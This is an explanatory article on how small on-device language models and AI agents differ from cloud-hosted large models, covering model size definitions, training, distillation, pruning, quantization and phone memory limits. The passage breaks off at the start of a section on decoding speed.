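# Small language models and AI agents compared with cloud-hosted large language models

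## What separates small models, agents and cloud-hosted large models?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Most people know such models through ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, where a large model in a company's data centre answers their questions over the internet. Two other kinds of system have spread alongside these services. Small language models run on a phone, a laptop or an office server. AI agents use a model of any size to do things through software, such as sending a message or editing a file. The size of a model, the place where it runs and what happens to its output are separate matters, so these systems don't fit on a single scale from a modest private model on a phone to a powerful agent in the cloud.

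### Basic vocabulary

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine its output, and its size is the number of parameters, usually in the billions (the "4B" in the name Qwen3-4B means four billion). During training, a developer adjusts the parameters over a very large body of text until the model predicts the next token well. Using the finished model is called inference. For each new token of an answer, a computer runs the text so far through the parameters. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including the question, any documents and the answer as it grows.

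Some developers publish a model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, subject to a licence. These are called open-weight models, and they include Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. The companies behind the best-known chatbots don't publish the weights of their flagship models, so the public can use those models only through a provider's servers.

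### Size, location and action

A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. A local model runs on hardware that the user or their organisation controls. Either kind can be small or large.

Small models run in data centres too. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, tested models as small as Gemma 3 1B on Nvidia's H200 and B200 data-centre chips and on an Apple desktop computer. With identical models, the data-centre hardware delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the local hardware. A company that wants cheap answers to simple requests therefore has a good reason to host a small model.

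Conversely, some large models can run at home. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weights model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters, fits in the 128 GB of memory of an Apple M4 Max machine, according to the same study. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Ditch the data center* said that a laptop with that much memory can run very large models entirely offline. Few people own such a laptop, and the article calls 128 GB "the monster tier".

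Whether a model serves as a chatbot or as part of an agent depends on what happens to its output. *One day, one feature* (k33g, 2026), which describes a small agent program for local models, explains that a model by itself only produces text. If the model writes a tool call, which gives the name of a command and its arguments in an agreed format, the program around it runs the command and returns the result. The same downloaded file can therefore serve as a chatbot in one application, where a person reads the text, and as the core of an agent in another, where software runs the commands in it.

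An agent on a user's phone may depend completely on cloud-hosted models. Cyclon, a start-up that presented its phone in November 2026, has agents operate the owner's existing apps through the owner's own accounts. The Indian Express (2026) describes a demonstration in which a user asks the phone to find a contract in Google Drive, share the link with a friend on WhatsApp and then call that friend. The phone stores the agent's memory, but requests, messages, location and the contents of the screen go to outside AI providers. Lautier, in *Cyclon*, objects that the company names neither the models nor the firms that run them. LesMobiles' *Cyclon* (2026) reports that the company plans a device with stronger local models and the cloud as a supplement. That could move some of the work onto the phone, though the owner would give the same instructions and might not notice the change.

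Other agents need no provider. In September, Kotwani and Mullen (2026) announced in *Introducing Support for Local AI Models in the Antigravity SDK* that developers could use Google's Antigravity toolkit to build agents that run completely offline on a computer, at first with Gemma 4 26B A4B. For phones, Google's AI Edge Gallery app includes a demonstration agent, Mobile Actions, that uses a local model, FunctionGemma.

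Many systems fall between these cases, and calling them "local" can mislead. People install the agent program OpenClaw on their own machines, but Qualcomm (2026) writes that most setups run only the coordinating software there and leave "the heavy thinking" to a cloud model. (Qualcomm sells chips for devices, so it has an interest in this mixed arrangement, but no obvious reason to overstate how much work goes to the cloud.) An experimental feature of AI Edge Gallery splits the work the other way. According to Google, the model on the phone picks a tool and writes the call, and a separate server then executes the request, so some data may leave the phone even though the model is local.

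*Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, describes the plan for Apple's new Siri as some combination of Google's Gemini models with two private hosting services, Google's Confidential Inference and Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Queries and private data would leave the phone for servers with stronger privacy protections than an ordinary cloud service is meant to have, but the model would still be hosted.

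### What counts as small

Researchers have not agreed on how small a small model is. Some set the limit at one billion parameters and others at ten billion, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Small Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The survey instead proposes a range that depends on the task and the hardware. The lower bound is the smallest size at which a model shows the abilities a specialised task needs, and the upper bound is the largest size the available hardware can handle. This definition is too flexible, because the same model could count as small for one task and machine but not for another. The survey's own list of models includes only those with up to seven billion parameters.

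In *Small Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) defined small models as those with 100 million to 5 billion parameters, a range chosen to cover devices from smartwatches to tablets. They set the upper limit at 5 billion because models with 7 billion parameters still ran mostly in the cloud in September 2024, and added that the meaning of "small" could change as devices gained memory.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers one user's requests fast enough to be practical. It classes every other language model as large. Belcak and colleagues were comfortable counting most models under ten billion parameters as small in 2025, but they tie that figure to the year's hardware, arguing that a definition based on parameter count goes out of date with the next generation of devices.

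Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, sets a memory limit for its phone tests. Under its *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology*, a model qualifies if it fits in 8 GB after quantization, which means storing the parameters with fewer bits. The 8 GB must also hold the working memory the model needs for a context of about 8,000 tokens.

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with five billion parameters needs 10 GB for the parameters alone. At 4 bits it needs 2.5 GB. Wang and colleagues give a figure of about 202.5 GB for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters at 4 bits, far more than any phone has. At 4 bits, 8 GB could hold nearly 16 billion parameters, less the space for context, so the memory rule can include models that the other definitions exclude.

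Hardware has moved the boundary as Lu and colleagues expected. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* reported two models of nine billion parameters running on an iPhone 17 Pro. Each took up 6.9 GB of the phone's 12 GB of memory, which left limited room for the operating system and other apps, and each needed more than 25 seconds to read a 1,024-token prompt and write a 256-token reply. Only 33 of the 41 model builds in the benchmark ran successfully on that phone. Belcak and colleagues' definition has the advantage that it requires a model to be useful on a device as well as fit in its memory.

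### Active and total parameters

Parameter counts are also hard to compare because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A conventional, or dense, model uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of its network into many blocks, called experts, and a selecting component picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for one token are called active parameters. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open-weights example, has 47 billion parameters, of which about 12.9 billion are active per token.

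In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of active parameters largely determines how much computation, and therefore time and energy, each token takes. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model occupies, because any expert may be used for the next token. Saad-Falcon and colleagues wanted to measure efficiency, so they classed models with up to 20 billion active parameters as local and checked separately whether each one fitted in a given machine's memory.

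Models with fewer active parameters ran faster in tests on real devices. In Artificial Analysis' phone tests, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a mixture-of-experts model with roughly eight billion parameters, about one billion of them active, completed an exchange in 5.7 seconds. The nine-billion-parameter models took more than 25 seconds for the same exchange, though other differences between the models may explain part of the gap. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026), a personal blog post, reports a similar result on one MacBook Pro. Gemma 4 26B A4B, whose name indicates 26 billion total and about 4 billion active parameters, generated text faster than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, but the post recommends the 26B model only to people with memory to spare.

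GPT-OSS-120B counts as a local model under some definitions but not others. The Stanford study includes it as local because it has fewer than 20 billion active parameters, but it also meets the study's threshold for a frontier model, which is at least 100 billion total parameters. It is far too big for Artificial Analysis' 8 GB limit, and a machine with 128 GB is hardly the common consumer device that Belcak and colleagues have in mind. It is best described as a large model that some people can run locally. Because definitions differ this much, one source's results about "small" or "local" models can be applied to another's only after checking which models each included. On an ordinary phone or laptop, memory usually rules a model out before speed does.

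### What counts as an agent

An agent is a system in which a model chooses actions, software carries them out, and the results inform the next choice. The model is one component of the agent, and the ordinary code around it matters as much to what the agent can do.

Authors use "agent" more loosely than this. Tom's Guide contrasts a chatbot, which waits for questions, with "agentic AI", which receives a goal, tools and permission to act, then works in a loop until the job is done. It distinguishes agents by their autonomy, although they differ widely in how much they have. Qualcomm emphasizes the software layer that invokes tools and coordinates tasks, and writes that without it agents "would simply answer your questions".

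Belcak and colleagues use "agent" and "agentic system" interchangeably and apply both terms to two different designs. In language model agency, the model itself decides which tools to call and in what order. In code agency, a conventional program controls the sequence and consults a model at particular steps. For example, a program might use a model to extract the amount and date from each incoming invoice and then file the result itself. This program counts as agentic under code agency. Under a narrower definition that requires the model to choose what happens next, it is an automated workflow that contains a model.

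The case for small models depends partly on how broadly "agent" is defined. Extracting a date from an invoice is a narrow, repetitive job whose result code can often check, while planning twenty steps across several applications is much harder. The claim that small models can do most of an agent's work is easier to defend if "agent" includes a program that extracts dates from invoices.

### Control, data and consequences

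The provider of a hosted model can replace or withdraw it for every user. A downloaded model is a file on the user's own disk. *How to Run AI Locally on Your PC, Mac or Phone* (2026), a consumer guide from Quick Online Tips, lists as an advantage that a local model "doesn't change under you". The guide is a weak source, but the point follows from how the model is stored. For the same reason, a developer who finds a fault cannot recall copies that users have already downloaded, and safeguards that run on the provider's servers do not apply to those copies.

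Models that come with other software are an exception. They run on the user's hardware, but the company that supplies the software can change them in an update. Lu and colleagues note that Google, Samsung and Apple build small models into their phones, and Search Engine Journal's *Using Local (AI) Compute To Reduce Reliance On Frontier Models* describes a version of Google's Gemini Nano that the Chrome browser downloads when needed.

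| System | Who controls the hardware | Who can update or withdraw the model | What data leaves the device | What the system can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a hosted model | The provider | The provider | Prompts and any files the user adds | Nothing directly; a person reads the text |
| Chatbot with a local model | The user or the user's organisation | The user, for downloaded open weights; the vendor, for a built-in model | None for inference | Nothing directly; a person reads the text |
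| Phone agent with hosted models, such as Cyclon | The user has the phone; providers run the models | The providers | Requests, messages, location and screen contents, within limits the user can set | Messages, calls and content in the apps the user leaves on |
| Agent with a local model, such as one built with the Antigravity toolkit | The user or the user's organisation | The user, for downloaded open weights | None when fully offline; otherwise whatever its tools send | Files, programs and accounts that its tools can reach |

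## How is a small language model made capable?

A language model that fits on a phone can have only a limited number of parameters, so its developer tries to make it as capable as possible within that limit. The developer gathers and filters text, trains a model to predict it (pre-training), often using a larger model's predictions as a guide, and then trains the model on examples of good answers and tool calls (post-training). Some developers instead start with a larger model and remove parts of it. Liquid AI, an American company that makes models for phones and laptops, has described its methods in unusual detail, but most of the evidence for how well they work comes from its own tests.

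### Choosing the data

A small model can't store everything, so its developer has to decide what the training text should favour. Liquid AI trained the dense models in its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) on about 75% English text, 20% text in other languages and 5% code. It raised the share of code to 15% for its larger mixture-of-experts model.

Developers also save some of their best text for later in training. Liquid AI first trained the dense LFM2 models on 10 trillion tokens, with a context of 4,096 tokens. In a second stage, known as mid-training, it used another trillion tokens of higher-quality text, including long documents, with a context of 32,768 tokens. For LFM3-1.7B, which the company released in October 2026, mid-training took up the last 3.5 trillion of 22 trillion tokens. According to Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), that text included records of agents at work and many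 kinds of tool call.

Ordinary web pages contain few tool calls, which is one reason developers use synthetic data (text written by another model). Meta trained Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for home computers, on a mix of synthetic and ordinary text in more than 100 languages, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026).

Synthetic text can carry the errors and habits of the model that wrote it, so it needs filtering. For LFM2's post-training data, people at Liquid AI first checked a sample from each dataset, and a group of models then scored the answers for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Software removed clichés, duplicates and questions that resembled benchmark questions. Removing examples with nearly the same meaning as others cut the most data.

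### Training past the compute-optimal point

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more training text. They analyzed more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate, as *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (2026) recounts. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same amount of training computation. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, a ratio that became a rule of thumb.

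Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, give the formula behind the rule. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger N means a smaller D. The compute-optimal point is the combination of N and D with the lowest loss for that budget.

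Developers of small models now train far beyond it:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | about 290 |
| Gemma 7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | about 860 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 0.35 billion | 28 trillion | about 80,000 |
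| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.69 billion | about 34 trillion | about 12,600 |
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 22 trillion | about 12,900 |

The Llama 3 ratio comes from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and the Llama 2 and Gemma token counts come from Roberts and colleagues. Liquid AI's August 2026 announcement, *LFM2.5-2.6B*, says the model was trained on about 34 trillion tokens. The model card, *LFM2.5-2.6B-Base*, gives the same token count and the more exact parameter count. The smallest model in the table has the highest ratio because the company extended its training from 10 trillion tokens to 28 trillion, according to Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M*.

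By the 6ND estimate, Liquid AI used about 5.5 × 10²³ operations to train LFM2.5-2.6B, which has 2.7 billion parameters. DeepMind used slightly more, about 5.9 × 10²³, to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion. The benefit of the smaller model comes at inference, which takes about 2N operations per token, so it needs about one twenty-sixth as much computation for each token.

Training happens once, but every answer uses more compute for inference. Under these formulas, total inference compute overtakes training compute once a model has processed three tokens for every token it was trained on, because 2N × 3D = 6ND. For LFM2.5-2.6B, that is about 100 trillion tokens across all copies of the model. A million users whose agents each process 100,000 tokens a day would reach that total in less than three years.

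Memory is probably the stronger reason on a phone. With the same training budget, the 20-token rule would suggest a model of about 68 billion parameters, which might well be better but wouldn't fit. With N fixed by the device's memory, the developer can only improve the data or add more of it. Adding more text has diminishing returns. If β is 0.3, doubling the training text reduces the last term of the formula by about a fifth and leaves the term for model size unchanged.

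Roberts and colleagues tested another reason for overtraining, that a smaller model can make more attempts at a problem with the same amount of inference computation. They fitted their predictions to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters and compared the best overtrained model with the best compute-optimal one on eight tasks. Both had the same inference budget, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model reached 49.9% with about 27 attempts, while a 455-million-parameter model reached 27.3% with about two.

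The overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks, but this evidence for overtraining is weaker than it looks. Extra attempts help only if the correct one can be identified, which is easier for code with tests than for a factual answer. Both models also scored below 2% on three of the four established benchmarks. The overtrained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), but the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell somewhat. Roberts and colleagues connect this drop with earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

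### Distillation

Ordinary pre-training gives a model one correct answer at each position, the token that came next in the training text. In distillation, a larger model called the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the developer trains the small model, called the student, to match those probabilities.

Developers commonly measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and Q(x) is the student's, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of

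P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

and it is zero when the two agree exactly. Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities first, using a number called the temperature, τ. They raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to add up to one. The distillation loss is then τ² times the divergence between the flattened probabilities. The factor τ² keeps the training signal from becoming too weak at high temperatures.

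Suppose that the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and that only three tokens are possible:

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Teacher, τ = 2 | Student, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.594 | 0.415 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.257 | 0.322 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.149 | 0.263 |

At τ = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the three terms are 0.376, −0.104 and −0.069, and the loss is 0.203. At τ = 2, the divergence is 0.070, and multiplying by four gives a loss of 0.281.

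The temperature also changes what the student learns from the example. Training adjusts the student's score for each token in proportion to the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities. At τ = 1, the gaps for Sydney and Melbourne are both 0.15. At τ = 2, they are about 0.06 and 0.11, so training lowers Melbourne's score more than Sydney's. A higher temperature gives more weight to the differences among unlikely tokens. Ordinary training on the word "Canberra" would push the probabilities of both other cities towards zero without showing the student that Sydney is the more plausible mistake.

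Storing a full set of probabilities for trillions of tokens would take an enormous amount of space. Liquid AI used an earlier model, LFM1-7B, as the teacher for LFM2 and kept only its 32 most likely tokens at each position, from a vocabulary of 65,536. The LFM2 loss has one part for the total probability on those 32 tokens and another for how that probability is divided among them. Temperature applies only to the second part. If the example above kept just Canberra and Sydney, the two parts at τ = 1 would be 0.094 and 0.109, which again add up to 0.203. The match is exact because the example leaves out only one token. LFM2's training leaves out 65,504, and the student gets no information about how the teacher ranked them.

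The student receives the teacher's predictions on text the developer chose, but not the teacher's parameters. The teacher therefore doesn't pass on facts that never come up in that text, and the student may be too small to retain some that do. The student can also learn the teacher's mistakes. For example, a teacher that favours Sydney as the capital of Australia trains the student to favour it too.

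Safety behaviour doesn't transfer automatically either. A student model learns how its teacher responds to dangerous requests only if the training text contains such requests. It doesn't inherit filters that run on a hosted teacher's servers, because they aren't part of the model. Liquid AI filtered LFM2's fine-tuning data to remove examples that contained refusals, presumably to keep the model from refusing reasonable requests. A developer who wants a small model to refuse certain requests has to train and test for that separately.

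### Pruning

Pruning removes the parts of a trained model that contribute least to its output. A developer can set individual parameters to zero, but this saves little memory or time on ordinary chips, which still store and multiply the zeros. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as layers or attention heads, and leaves a smaller model that runs on normal software.

For example, each of LFM2-1.2B's 16 layers contains a feed-forward block, which processes one token at a time. Each block has 8,192 internal units and about 50 million parameters, so removing a quarter of the units from every block would eliminate about 200 million of the model's 1.2 billion parameters.

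Pruning damages a model, so developers usually train it again afterwards, often by distillation from the original. Meta made the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 this way. It pruned Llama 3.1 8B and used the predictions of the 8B and 70B models to recover some of the lost performance. This approach requires a good larger model, and the pruned model keeps much of the larger one's design, even if a different design would run faster on a phone.

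### Post-training for instructions and tools

A pre-trained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on conversations with good responses. Liquid AI used about 5.4 million examples for its dense LFM2 models. Of these examples, 10% covered tool use, and another 13% taught the models to answer from documents supplied with the question.

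The company put the examples in order of difficulty. It gave questions with checkable answers to 12 models, recorded how many models answered each question correctly, and used the results to predict the difficulty of the other examples. Training then moved from easy examples to hard ones.

In the next stage, preference training, LFM2 produced five responses to each prompt and a group of models scored them. Training made the best response more likely and the worst one less likely. Liquid AI then averaged or otherwise combined the parameters of several trained versions. This step, called model merging, takes little compute.

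Liquid AI trained LFM2.5-2.6B through a longer process meant for agents. It trained copies of the model as specialists in areas such as mathematics, code and tool use, then used them to teach a student model. The student wrote its own response to each prompt, and the specialist for that subject gave feedback on every token. This method, called on-policy distillation, corrects mistakes the student actually makes, whereas a student that learns only from a teacher's finished answers has little guidance after its own first error. Meta also used on-policy distillation for Muse Glimmer.

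The last stage was reinforcement learning, which makes successful behaviour more likely. The model worked through realistic tasks inside agent programs such as OpenClaw, and its reward depended on another model's assessment, automatic checks and a safety requirement. Each run used a randomly chosen program, so the model had to work with different tools and instructions. Post-training of this kind is much of the reason recent small models can produce reliable tool calls, but the company hasn't published a test that separates its effect from that of the additional pre-training.

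### Architectures for small devices

Most language models rely on attention, which lets each new token draw on every earlier one. The model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token, so memory use grows with the length of the text. Attention runs in several parallel parts called heads. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values.

LFM2-1.2B uses attention in only six of its 16 layers. In each of those six, 32 heads share eight sets of keys and values, which cuts the storage for keys and values to a quarter. At 16 bits per number and the full context of 32,768 tokens, they take up about 0.4 GB. They would take up about 4.3 GB if all 16 layers used attention and every head had its own set.

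The other ten layers are short convolutions, which combine each token with the two before it. Before and after this step, the model multiplies the numbers by factors calculated from the input to strengthen or suppress parts of the signal. Such a layer takes little compute and stores only the last few tokens. State-space layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size. They can carry information over long distances, but the summary loses detail, so they're weaker at finding an exact name or number from much earlier in the text. Designs that use either kind of layer usually keep some attention to retrieve such details.

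Liquid AI chose the LFM2 design through what it calls a hardware-in-the-loop search. Engineers ran each candidate on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra and an AMD laptop processor, measured its speed and peak memory use, and rejected any that went over the limits. They also trained candidates on a common dataset, tested them on more than 50 internal evaluations, and kept those with the best combinations of quality, speed and memory use. The search repeatedly selected designs that combined short convolutions with a few attention layers, and adding state-space layers brought no overall improvement. An earlier search had estimated efficiency from the size of the stored keys and values, which poorly predicted speed and memory use on real devices.

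It helps to measure speed on the actual device, because the faster of two models on a phone can be the slower one on a laptop. In Liquid AI's tests with a 4,000-token prompt, IBM's hybrid Granite-4.0-H-350M generated 119 tokens per second on a Galaxy S25 phone, against 71 for the standard Granite-4.0-350M. On the laptop, the standard model was faster, at 166 tokens per second against 123 for the hybrid.

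The company reports that LFM2 models run up to twice as fast on ordinary processors as others of similar size. On the Galaxy S25, LFM2-1.2B processed a 1,000-token prompt at 335 tokens per second and generated text at 70, compared with 229 and 55 for Llama 3.2 1B. The speed advantage holds against several competitors, but not all. Google's Gemma 3 1B processed prompts faster than LFM2-1.2B on the phone and was faster in every test on the laptop, although it scored much lower on knowledge tests.

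For LFM3, Liquid AI extended the search to 14 combinations of device and software. The chosen design has 13 convolution layers, six full attention layers and five layers of sliding-window attention, which covers only the latest 256 tokens. The company found that, relative to its size, LFM3-1.7B was as fast as LFM2-1.2B on short prompts and about 25% faster with 8,000 tokens in the context.

The LFM2 family also includes a mixture-of-experts model, LFM2-8B-A1B. Most of its layers contain 32 experts and use four at a time, so 1.5 billion of its 8.3 billion parameters are active. On the Galaxy S25, it generated 49 tokens per second, compared with 34 for the dense LFM2-2.6B, but processed the prompt more slowly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone* reports that the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has 128 experts.

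### How much a small model knows

None of these methods removes the limit on how many facts a small model can store. A model can learn a rule of grammar once and apply it to millions of sentences, but it has to store facts such as a minor politician's birthplace separately, and each one helps with very few sentences.

The four dense LFM2 models allow a fairly clean comparison of sizes because the same developer trained each on 11 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge where guessing gives about 25%, scores rose from 43% for the model with 350 million parameters to 50% for 700 million, 55% for 1.2 billion and 64% for 2.6 billion. The smallest model scored lowest even though it had by far the most training text per parameter.

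AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall without multiple-choice options and distinguishes wrong answers from refusals to guess. Liquid AI ran its public questions on six small models in October 2026. Its accuracy and hallucination rates imply these results:

| Model | Total parameters | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 7% | 7% | 86% |
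| MiniCPM5 2B | 2.5 billion | 9% | 14% | 77% |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7 billion | 16% | 73% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 10% | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7 billion | 13% | 41% | 46% |

No model answered a fifth of the questions correctly. The number of wrong answers varied much more between models than the number of correct ones, which suggests that training can more easily teach a small model to decline questions it can't answer than add knowledge. LFM3-1.7B answered slightly fewer questions correctly than LFM2.5-2.6B but gave far fewer wrong answers. Qwen3.5-4B gave the most correct answers, perhaps partly because it guessed so often, but it answered nearly three-quarters of the questions incorrectly.

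These scores depend heavily on how the test is run. The overall score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Liquid AI reported a score of −50 for Qwen3.5-9B in its August announcement and −28 in October, and the October figure covers only the public questions. Small differences in the table are therefore a poor basis for choosing a model.

Retrieval can supply some of the missing knowledge. Software searches the web or a collection of documents and puts the relevant text in the context window, so the model can read a fact instead of recalling it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, LFM3-1.7B scored 7.2% without tools and 13.9% with them. Liquid AI attributes the improvement to search. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose only from 16.4% to 17.5%, so the gap shrank from about nine points to less than four.

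A model with search tools still needs some knowledge to write a useful query, recognise a reliable source and combine what it finds. Qwen3.5-4B's score fell from 12.8% to 11.6% when it used tools, so access to a search engine doesn't guarantee better answers. Without an internet connection, a local model can search only documents stored on the device.

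## What does it take to run a model on a phone or laptop?

A phone or laptop usually has to hold the whole model in memory, along with the text the model is working on. It also has to read that memory fast enough to answer at a useful speed. Quantization helps with both, and makes a four-billion-parameter model small enough for many recent phones. But the long prompts that agents use can take up more memory than the model itself.

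### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the device processes the prompt. It already has all the tokens, so it can load a block of parameters from memory and use it on hundreds of tokens before loading the next block. In the second, decoding, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the device has to read the parameters again for every token.

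A model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion arithmetic operations per token. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured about 4.2 trillion operations per second on the graphics processor (GPU) of a Xiaomi 15 phone, and a memory bandwidth of up to 60 GB per second. At those rates, the arithmetic for one token takes about 2 milliseconds, but reading 2 GB of parameters takes 33 milliseconds, so the GPU spends most of the decoding phase waiting for memory. In prefill, the GPU can use one 33-millisecond read for 256 tokens. The arithmetic for those tokens takes about half a second, so arithmetic speed sets the limit.

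Many phones also have a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip component built for the large matrix multiplications in AI models. The Xiaomi's NPU reached 16 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but it read main memory directly at only about 40 GB per second. NPUs therefore process prompts quickly but often generate answers slowly, so an advertised figure in trillions of operations per second is a poor guide to how quickly an answer will appear. On a OnePlus 15 running Qwen2.5-1.5B, the NPU processed a prompt at 1,464 tokens per second and generated text at 23, while the phone's general-purpose processor (CPU) processed the prompt at 300 and generated text at 56.

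### Quantization

Developers commonly release a model with 16 bits per parameter. Quantization software replaces each weight w with a small integer q and stores a scale s for each group of weights:

w ≈ s × q

A 4-bit integer has 16 possible values, such as −8 to 7. In the group below, the largest weight is 0.70, and dividing it by 7 gives a scale of 0.10. The software divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result to the nearest integer.

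| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored integer | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.00 |

A single large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the first weight were 2.10, the scale would be 0.30, and 0.11 would become zero as well. Common formats limit this effect by using small groups. A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" file usually takes a little more than 4 bits per weight.

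The simplest approach, post-training quantization, rounds the weights of a finished model. In quantization-aware training, the developer simulates the rounding during training, so the model can learn weights that work well after rounding. Apple used this method for its latest models, and Liquid AI combines it with distillation. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5 Q4_0* (2026) reports that the company's models trained this way for a fast but crude 4-bit format beat the standard 4-bit option. The 1.2-billion-parameter model scored within half a point of a 5-bit version. These are the developer's own tests, but they suggest that much of the loss from crude rounding is avoidable.

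Cai and colleagues measured accuracy by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sample of text better. All their models had 4-bit weights, but perplexity still varied with the software, from 18.0 to 20.9 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some software also quantizes the activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates as it processes text. In Qualcomm's software, quantizing activations more than doubled the speed of two Llama 3.2 models and cut energy per token by over half, but it raised perplexity by 4.7% for the 3B model and 20.7% for the 1B model.

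Some failures that look like damage from quantization are software faults. When llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models, ran two quantized models on the NPU, their perplexity was above 1,000 because the program read from the wrong part of memory. The same models worked normally on the CPU and GPU.

Perplexity is also a rough guide to an agent's reliability. A slightly worse choice of words hardly matters in conversation, but one wrong character in a tool call can make the call fail. Compression may affect both a model's accuracy and which requests it refuses, so developers need to test the compressed version that users will run.

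### The memory budget

At 4 bits, or half a byte each, four billion parameters take up 2 GB, or about 2.25 GB with the scales.

The model also needs room for its key-value cache, the keys and values it stores for earlier tokens. For a model that uses full attention in every layer, the size in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens

The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. A model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per value needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes for each token. With 2 GB of weights, the total grows as follows:

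| Tokens in context | Key-value cache | Weights and cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 GB | 2.1 GB |
| 4,096 | 0.54 GB | 2.5 GB |
| 28,000 | 3.67 GB | 5.7 GB |
| 65,536 | 8.59 GB | 10.6 GB |

A person's question to a chatbot may be 50 tokens long, but an agent's prompt also contains instructions, descriptions of its tools and the results of earlier actions. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) describes Wactorz, a home-automation system in which a model turns requests into commands for the devices in a particular house. The model needs a live list of the installed devices to name the right lamp or thermostat. A house with more devices needs a longer list, and the cache for a 28,000-token prompt would take up more memory than the weights.

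A downloaded model's advertised context window may be far larger than a phone can use. Artificial Analysis reports that practical context limits on phones are often below 4,000 tokens, and MacStories' *Foundation Models, Apps, and Shortcuts* gives a limit of 4,096 tokens for the on-device model that Apple opened to developers in 2025.

Storing the cache's values in 8 bits instead of 16 would shrink it from 3.67 GB to about 1.8 GB. The faster Qualcomm setting uses an 8-bit cache, so some of its loss of accuracy may come from that. Designs such as LFM2, which use attention in only a few layers, need far less memory for the cache. When the start of a prompt stays the same, as with tool descriptions, software can save time by keeping the cache for that part and processing only the new text, but the saved cache still takes up memory.

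Laptops have more memory, but not always on the graphics chip (GPU), where the model needs it. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested a laptop with 16 GB of main memory and an Nvidia RTX 4050 GPU with 6 GB of its own. The 5.7 GB in the example would barely fit on that GPU. On a Mac, the CPU and GPU share one pool of memory, so a model can use most of it.

### The speed ceiling

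During decoding, a device can't generate tokens faster than it can read the data for each one:

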